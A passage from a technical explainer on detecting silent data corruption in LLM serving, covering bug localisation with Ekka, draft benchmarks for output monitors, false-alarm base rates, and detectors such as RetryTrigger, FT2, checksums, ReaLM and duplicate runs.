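*X*<sub>*T*</sub> is the result from the system under test, *X*<sub>*R*</sub> is the trusted system's result at the same low precision, and *Y*<sub>*R*</sub> is its result at full precision. The tiny number *ε* prevents division by zero. If rounding alone moves the trusted result by 0.010, a correct part of the tested system that is off by 0.011 has a ratio of 1.1, and a faulty part that is off by 0.5 has a ratio of 50. In the experiments, 99% of correct parts stayed below about 1.4 and faulty parts ranged from 3.1 to 1,094, so the cut-off of 1.5 separates them well.

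Gu and colleagues tested Ekka on 17 real bugs in vLLM and a similar program, SGLang. Ekka names up to three suspects per attempt. It found the faulty part on the first attempt in 80% of cases and within five attempts in 88%, at about $30 per bug. Two general-purpose coding agents using the same language model did worse. Ekka also diagnosed four bugs that were still open, and the developers confirmed all four, though one of them is also among the 17.

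The success rate applies to bugs in the model's own calculations that the researchers could reproduce. These made up about half of the 70 resolved silent errors they studied. Others came from the surrounding software, such as the code that schedules requests.

The researchers consider Ekka less suitable for hardware corruption, which may leave no stable difference to trace. A one-off bit flip clearly leaves none, since a second run would be clean. A flipped weight does leave one, and it should be easier to find than a software bug. A healthy server with the same software and type of GPU could serve as the trusted system, with no need to match parts or convert formats. Nobody has reported testing Ekka this way.

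### Measuring how well a monitor works

A company that monitors its model's answers rarely knows how many problems it misses. In August 2026, the engineer Madhava Gaikwad proposed ways to measure this in three Internet-Drafts, working documents that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body that publishes many internet standards. The drafts are not standards, and they expire in February 2027 unless Gaikwad updates them.

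Gaikwad (2026), in *Benchmarking Terminology for Output Behavior Fault Detection*, applies fault injection to monitors. Testers change a model's behaviour on purpose at a known time and see whether the monitor reports it. The draft defines four main classes of fault:

- The model refuses more or fewer requests.
- More of its answers lack support in the documents supplied to it.
- More answers that break a stated policy get past the filters.
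- One of these changes affects a single version of the model while the others stay normal.

The draft also defines measures of the monitor's performance:

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Detection coverage | The share of injected faults of a given class and size that the monitor reports |
| Detection latency | The time from the start of a fault to the monitor's signal |
| Detection threshold magnitude | The smallest fault at which coverage reaches a chosen level |
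| False detection | A signal while no fault is present |

Latency can mislead when it is reported without coverage, because a monitor that catches only one fault in ten may still catch that one quickly. Lowering the alarm threshold also makes a monitor faster but produces more false detections. Gaikwad (2026), in *Benchmarking Methodology for Output Behavior Fault Detection*, therefore requires testers to publish the false detection rate with every latency figure and to run at least 20 trials for each combination of conditions.

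The methodology draft treats a shift smaller than two standard deviations of the normal readings as indistinguishable from normal variation. For a share *p* measured over *n* independent requests, the standard deviation is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), so detecting a shift of size *d* requires about

$$n = \frac{4p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

requests per reading. This helps to explain why the routing bug was so hard to see. Suppose 80% of answers normally pass some automatic quality check, and only 70% pass if the request goes to the wrong server. When the bug affected 0.8% of requests, the overall pass rate would have fallen by 0.08 percentage points, and each reading would have needed a million requests to show it. At the peak of 16%, the fall would have been 1.6 points, and 2,500 requests would have been enough.

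Two standard deviations is a lenient limit. If readings follow a bell curve, about 2.3% of normal ones fall that far below the average. A monitor that takes a reading every five minutes and uses this limit would raise six or seven false alarms a day.

The third draft, *Terminology for Reporting Output Behavior Incidents in Large Language Model Services* (Gaikwad, 2026), covers real incidents and defines detection as a signal from a monitor. An incident that a company first learns about from its users therefore has no detection time. If nobody knows when the bad answers began, the company must report the time to detection as undetermined, not as zero. By these rules, the seven minutes on OpenAI's status page are not a detection latency.

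The drafts are only partly suited to bit flips because they deal with changes in the behaviour of a whole service. A damaged weight that makes one server invent facts could count as a fault as the drafts define it, but a single answer that gives the wrong dose could not, since one answer barely changes any rate. None of the listed classes obviously covers nonsense or wrong arithmetic either, although the list is open to additions.

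### When almost every alarm is false

To catch single corrupted answers, a detector has to examine every output, and nearly all of them are fine. Suppose a fault corrupts one answer in a million. A detector catches 95% of corrupted answers and has a false alarm rate of 0.1%. If *π* is the share of corrupted answers, *s* the share of those that the detector catches and *a* the false alarm rate, the chance that an alarm is right is

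$$P(\text{corrupted} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi)a} = \frac{0.00000095}{0.00000095 + 0.000999999} \approx 0.00095$$

In a million answers, the detector raises about 1,000 false alarms and 0.95 correct ones, so it is right about once in a thousand alarms. The result depends heavily on how common corruption is:

| Share of answers corrupted | Correct alarms per million answers | False alarms per million answers | Share of alarms that are right |
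|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 0.95 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| One in a thousand | 950 | 999 | 49% |
| One in a hundred | 9,500 | 990 | 91% |
| One in two | 475,000 | 500 | 99.9% |

If one answer in a million were corrupted, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in a million for half of the alarms to be right. Chen and colleagues found that only 11.0% of the generative AI incidents raised by monitors at Microsoft were false alarms, but those monitors look for problems across a service rather than single bad answers.

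Whether a detector with so many false alarms is useful depends on what happens after an alarm. If a person spent five minutes on each alarm, checking the alarms from a million answers would take about 83 hours and find one corruption. If the server generates the answer again instead, it does about 0.1% more work. The second run removes the effect of a one-off bit flip, but after a weight flip it would have to be on another server.

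Counting alarms by server makes them much more informative. A healthy server that answers 1,000 requests will raise one false alarm on average. If a flipped weight corrupts 5% of its answers, the same detector will raise about 48. If false alarms are independent, a healthy server would raise ten or more in only about one in nine million such batches. They may not be independent, especially where a user's messages keep going to the same server. For example, someone practising Thai in an English conversation could repeatedly set off a check for unexpected characters.

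## Automatic detectors that need no fault-free copy

A detector in a running service can examine the finished text, the token probabilities, the numbers inside the network or the arithmetic that produced them. Checking the text can show that an answer is broken, but not whether a fault broke it. A detector can find the fault itself by checking the arithmetic, although this doesn't show whether the fault harmed the answer.

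### Checks on the finished text

A program can detect repetition by counting how many of a text's four-word sequences are different. Forty copies of "The last ferry leaves at 9 pm" contain 277 such sequences but only 7 different ones, or 2.5%. In ordinary prose, nearly all are different. If the program counts while the model is writing, it can stop a token storm early. Songs and tables also repeat, so the cutoff for flagging repetition has to suit the kind of text.

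A language identifier compares the letters and words of a passage with typical patterns in each language. It can easily detect an answer that switches from English to Chinese. A single word, such as the "emergency" in the French example from Jiao and Yu, gives it little evidence. A parser can check code and tool calls.

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model that reads it:

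$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \ln p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right)$$

If each of 100 tokens has a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2. Replacing one of them with a token that has a probability of one in a million raises it only to 2.3, which is well within the normal variation between texts. A detector should therefore also check the probability of the least likely token. It should treat very low perplexity as suspicious too, because repetitive output, such as a run of exclamation marks, becomes easy to predict after the first few tokens.

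A damaged model may assign a high probability to its own nonsense, so an undamaged model should score the text. This requires an extra pass over the text, whereas the other text checks need almost no compute.

Wen and colleagues didn't test any detectors. Their results suggest that a repetition or parsing check should catch the token corruption they saw at high bit error rates, but that most of the logical corruption at low rates would pass every check in this group. Text checks are therefore more useful when the hardware is failing badly than when it flips an occasional bit.

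### Probabilities behind the words

RetryTrigger, the system by Jiao and Yu, looks for unusual patterns in the model's scores. It works like this:

1. The researchers run a model with and without a fault. Each fault flips one or two bits in a value that a randomly chosen linear layer has just calculated.
2. For each token, a program records 11 features. They include the three highest probabilities, the gap between the top two, the average and spread of the raw scores, and the time taken. Another is the entropy, −Σ *p* ln *p*, which is high when many tokens have similar probabilities.
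3. A small classifier made of decision trees learns which combinations of features accompany a corrupted output.
4. In use, the classifier examines either each token as it appears or the average over the finished answer. If it raises an alarm, the model generates the answer again, and the system accepts the second version unconditionally.

With one flipped bit, the average share of corrupted outputs across seven models with up to 7 billion weights fell from 3.96% to about 0.28%. The average reduction was 92.97% with one flipped bit and 89.90% with two. In these tests, the second run could also contain a fault, which Jiao and Yu name as a major cause of the remaining corruption. One-off faults are much rarer in real use, so retries should succeed more often.

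The definition of corruption in this test was fairly careful. People checked every output a program had marked as different and removed those that were grammatical and had the same meaning. For code, they mostly relied on the program's comparison.

The paper's average overhead of 4.12% is the share of runs that triggered a retry. It leaves out the time spent calculating and checking the features, which adds much more. With the faster of the two policies for each model, total time rose by between 12% and 180%. For the largest model, it rose from 0.78 to 1.08 seconds per answer.

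The false alarm rate for T5-Small was 0.05%, but this counts each token as a separate sample. If false alarms are independent, a 200-token answer would have about a 10% chance of at least one.

Most of the faults in the experiment produced infinite or not-a-number values, which are easy to recognise. Comparing the classifier with a simple check for such values would show how much the classifier adds.

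A detector that uses only running time and statistics of the output scores can miss fluent mistakes. Suppose the correct scores give "9" a probability of 0.50 and "10" a probability of 0.44, and a fault swaps them. The highest probability is still 0.50, the gap between the top two is still 0.06, and the entropy and raw score statistics don't change either. None of these measures depends on which token has which score, so only the running time could reveal the fault.

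Other researchers use similar signals to find ordinary false statements. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (Villani, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) combines the average entropy of an answer's tokens with the maximum, because averaging can hide a single very uncertain token. The method needs only one pass and performed about as well as methods that generate several answers. *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (Moslonka, 2025) uses only the probabilities of about ten of the most likely tokens at each step, so its method works with services that don't provide the rest, whereas RetryTrigger needs the full set of scores.

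Neither of these detectors was designed for hardware faults. They might catch a fault that leaves the model uncertain, but they would give the same warning for a question the model can't answer even without a fault.

### Limits on the numbers inside the network

FT2, by Sun and colleagues, looks for values outside their normal range and corrects them immediately. Earlier methods of this kind learned the normal range from training data, which took up to 217.5 hours on one GPU. FT2 learns it from the request itself:

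1. It selects the critical layers. A linear layer is critical if no activation function or scaling step comes between it and the next linear layer, since these steps can shrink a huge value.
2. While the model produces the first token, FT2 records the highest and lowest value in each critical layer, then doubles these bounds.
3. For every later token, it moves any value outside the bounds to the nearest bound and replaces not-a-number with zero.

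Doubling the bound keeps more normal values within it. Without doubling, FT2 clipped so many correct values in one test that the model gave more wrong answers than it did with no protection. Moving values to the bound rather than to zero also limits the damage from false alarms, because language models normally have a few very large values.

Suppose the values in a layer run from −4 to 5 during the first token, so the bounds are −8 and 10. Here is what happens to four bit flips in FP16:

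| Correct value | Value after the flip | Value after FT2 | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01673 | 1096 | 10 | About 10 |
| 1.586 | Not-a-number | 0 | About 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.00003 | 0.00003 | About 3 |

FT2 reduces the huge error by 99% but does not correct the last two, because both faulty values are within the normal range. Sun and colleagues accept this because small faulty values rarely lead to wrong answers. When they do, the wrong answer is likely to be fluent.

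In tests with seven models, FT2 reduced the rate of corruption by 92.92% on average and took 3.42% more time, or 8.91% in the worst case. An output counted as corrupted if it did not contain the correct answer to a mathematics problem or a question about a passage. The researchers left out translation and summarisation because a program can't easily judge whether such outputs are correct.

The tests covered only faults in computation. A flipped weight would be harder to handle because it could produce huge values during the first token, which FT2 would then include in the normal range.

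### Checksums

A checksum tests the arithmetic itself. Suppose a layer multiplies activations *A* by weights *W*:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 6 \\ 7 & 8 \end{pmatrix}, \quad AW = \begin{pmatrix} 19 & 22 \\ 43 & 50 \end{pmatrix}$$

The columns of *A* add up to 4 and 6. Multiplying this row of sums by *W* gives 4 × 5 + 6 × 7 = 62 and 4 × 6 + 6 × 8 = 72, the column sums of the correct product. If a bit flip changes 50 to 58, the second column adds up to 80 instead of 72, so the error must be in that column. The same test on the rows gives 101 instead of 93 for the second row. Together, the two tests locate the wrong entry and show that it is 8 too high.

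For large matrices, the check takes little computation compared with the multiplication. But when a model writes one token for one user, *A* has only one row. Its column sums are the row itself, so the column test repeats the whole multiplication. The row test stays fast because software can add up the rows of the weights in advance. Sums stored in advance can also reveal a weight that changes later. If the program instead calculates the sums from the damaged weights, both sides of the comparison contain the same error and the check misses it.

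Integer sums are exact, so any mismatch means an error. In BF16, rounding makes the two sides differ even on healthy hardware, and the detector needs a tolerance. Khosla (2026), in *Calibrating the Checksum*, set one by measuring about 80 million row sums without faults, aiming for one false alarm per million multiplications. Khosla then flipped bits in the product of two random 4,096 × 4,096 matrices:

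| Single flipped bit | Detected |
|---|---|
| One of the top four exponent bits | 83% |
| One of the lower four exponent bits | 69% |
| Sign bit | 78% |
| One of the top four fraction bits | 5% |
| One of the lowest three fraction bits | 0% |

The detector missed all 600 cases in which two or four of the lowest fraction bits were flipped. It even missed some flips in the top exponent bits, probably because a flip that shrinks a number changes it by no more than its own size. Khosla aimed to catch 90% of single exponent flips, but the detector caught 76% overall. The experiment involved no language model, so corruption here means only an altered number.

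Results on real faulty hardware are worse. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, used checksums on machines known to produce silent errors. The checks raised frequent alarms on one machine and few or none on the others. They suggest that many errors were too small or rare to detect, or occurred outside the matrix multiplications. The checks also slowed the chips slightly, which may have prevented some errors.

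A detector can cover more of the calculation by checking several steps at once. *Custom Algorithm-based Fault Tolerance for Attention Layers in Transformers* (Titopoulos, Alexandridis and Dimitrakopoulos, 2025) uses a single checksum for the whole attention calculation, including softmax, the step that turns scores into weights between 0 and 1. In the paper's chip design, this adds 5.3% to the hardware area and less than 1.9% to energy use.

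### Tolerating errors with ReaLM

Repeating every multiplication that contains an error can be wasteful. Xie and colleagues designed ReaLM for chips that run at a low voltage, which saves energy but causes frequent errors. It has four steps:

1. Extra circuits calculate checksums alongside each product, using integer arithmetic.
2. They subtract the expected sums from the actual ones and add up the differences.
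3. From this total they set a size limit, which is lower when the total is higher, and count the differences above it.
4. If there are too many for that part of the network, the chip repeats the multiplication at normal voltage. Otherwise it keeps the faulty result.

Xie and colleagues set the limits using fault-injection experiments. Some parts of the network, such as the key layer in attention, could tolerate a few huge errors or many tiny ones, but a moderate number of medium-sized errors caused serious damage. The attention output and down-projection layers are more sensitive and need stricter limits.

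In one test, errors in the key layer of a small model raised its perplexity by 18.54 without protection and by 0.29 with ReaLM. The extra circuits increased the chip's area by 1.42% and its power use by 1.79%. For this layer, ReaLM used 23% less energy than earlier protection methods, but for the most sensitive layers it used only about 2% to 3% less.

Xie and colleagues judged success by average scores, so ReaLM should prevent collapses into nonsense but could let a single wrong dose through.

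To save work, Huang and colleagues suggest applying checksums only to layers that keep or reduce the length of each row of numbers. In their tests, this prevented 80% to 90% of the accuracy loss while covering about 31% of the matrix multiplication work, a share estimated from the number of operations rather than from measured running time.

### Doing the work twice

The most general method is to generate the whole answer twice and compare the texts. If they differ, a third run can show which is right. The comparison catches nearly every one-off fault that changes the text, including mistakes that read fluently, because two independent faults are unlikely to produce the same wrong words. It also flags harmless rewordings. Running the model twice doubles the computing, and the method misses a flipped weight if both runs use the same damaged copy of the model.

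Huang and colleagues propose a version that needs less computation because it repeats only the first token. After the model reads the prompt, the system keeps the key-value cache, processes the last prompt token again and compares the two results. If they differ, it discards the run and starts over. The check found 82.20% of the accuracy-reducing computation faults that occurred before or during the first token. It increased the waiting time for that token by 3.37%.

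Most of the missed faults had damaged the cache, so both attempts used the same wrong information and could agree on the same wrong token. The researchers don't report a false alarm rate. Some false alarms seem likely, because the two attempts process different numbers of tokens at once, and the resulting rounding differences could change which token is chosen when two are nearly tied.

This method works best when the first token is the answer, as in a multiple-choice test. In the FT2 experiments, producing the first token took only 0.6% to 2.7% of the time for a mathematics answer, so most random faults would come later, and this method could miss them. FT2 is weaker during the first token, when it has no bounds yet and can correct only not-a-number values, so the two methods could complement each other.

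### Do the reductions apply to every class?

None of the tests of RetryTrigger, FT2, ReaLM or the repeated first token report separate results for syntactic and semantic corruption. The overall reduction does set a minimum for each class, though. If *C* is the overall reduction and *s* the share of corrupted outputs that were semantic before protection, the reduction in semantic corruption is at least

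$$1 - \frac{1 - C}{s}$$

With an overall reduction of 93%, this gives:

| Semantic share before protection | Smallest possible reduction in semantic corruption |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0% |
| 10% | 30% |
| 50% | 86% |
| 90% | 92% |

Semantic errors probably made up a large share of the corrupted outputs in the FT2 tests. In the earlier experiments with mathematics problems, computation faults produced more subtly wrong answers than distorted ones, although some of the wrong answers may have been ordinary mistakes. If at least half of the corrupted outputs in the FT2 tests were semantic, FT2 must have prevented most of the semantic ones. FT2 corrects only extreme values, but this result is still plausible because a huge error in one pass can produce a single wrong number and leave the rest of the text fluent.

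RetryTrigger's results for RoBERTa come closest to a separate figure for semantic corruption, because any change to RoBERTa's sentiment label is a change of meaning. RetryTrigger reduced these changes by 94.38% when one bit was flipped. But many of those faults may have produced not-a-number values, so the result may not apply to a fluent sentence with one wrong word.

The next table shows what each kind of detector should catch, judging by how it works. The entries are predictions, not measured rates.

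| Detector | Syntactic corruption | Semantic corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Text checks | Most of it | Very little |
| RetryTrigger | Most of it | Cases with unusual scores |
| FT2 | Most of it, after one-off faults | Cases that begin with an extreme value |
| Integer checksums | All cases that begin in a checked multiplication | The same |
| BF16 checksums | Most cases that begin in a checked multiplication | Only cases with a large enough numerical error |
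| Full duplication | Nearly all, after one-off faults | The same |

### Finding faults and finding harmful outputs

Suppose 1,000 faults occur in checked multiplications. Of these, 950 have no harmful effect, 40 produce fluent but wrong answers and 10 produce nonsense. A perfect checksum and a perfect test for nonsense would give very different results:

| | Checksum | Test for nonsense |
|---|---|---|
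| Alarms | 1,000 | 10 |
| Harmful outputs found | 50 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| Alarms for harmless faults | 950 | 0 |

Chai and colleagues found that 3% to 6% of deviations in attention and MLP layers led to a wrong output. A checksum that caught every deviation in those layers would therefore flag about 17 to 33 deviations for each one that caused a wrong output.

These extra alarms need not be a problem, because after a checksum alarm the chip can repeat one multiplication, a tiny part of the work for one token, and nobody has to decide whether the error would have mattered. An alarm about a finished answer usually means generating the whole answer again, so false alarms there waste more computation, especially when corruption is rare.

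Checksums also can't detect harm that doesn't come from faulty multiplication. If a model confidently gives the wrong date because it learned the wrong date, all the multiplications are correct. The same is true of the vLLM bug that limited how much earlier text the model could use, since the program correctly carried out the wrong calculation. Text checks and uncertainty scores could catch some of these answers.

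A harmless fault can still be worth recording, because a server that raises unusually many checksum alarms may have failing hardware.
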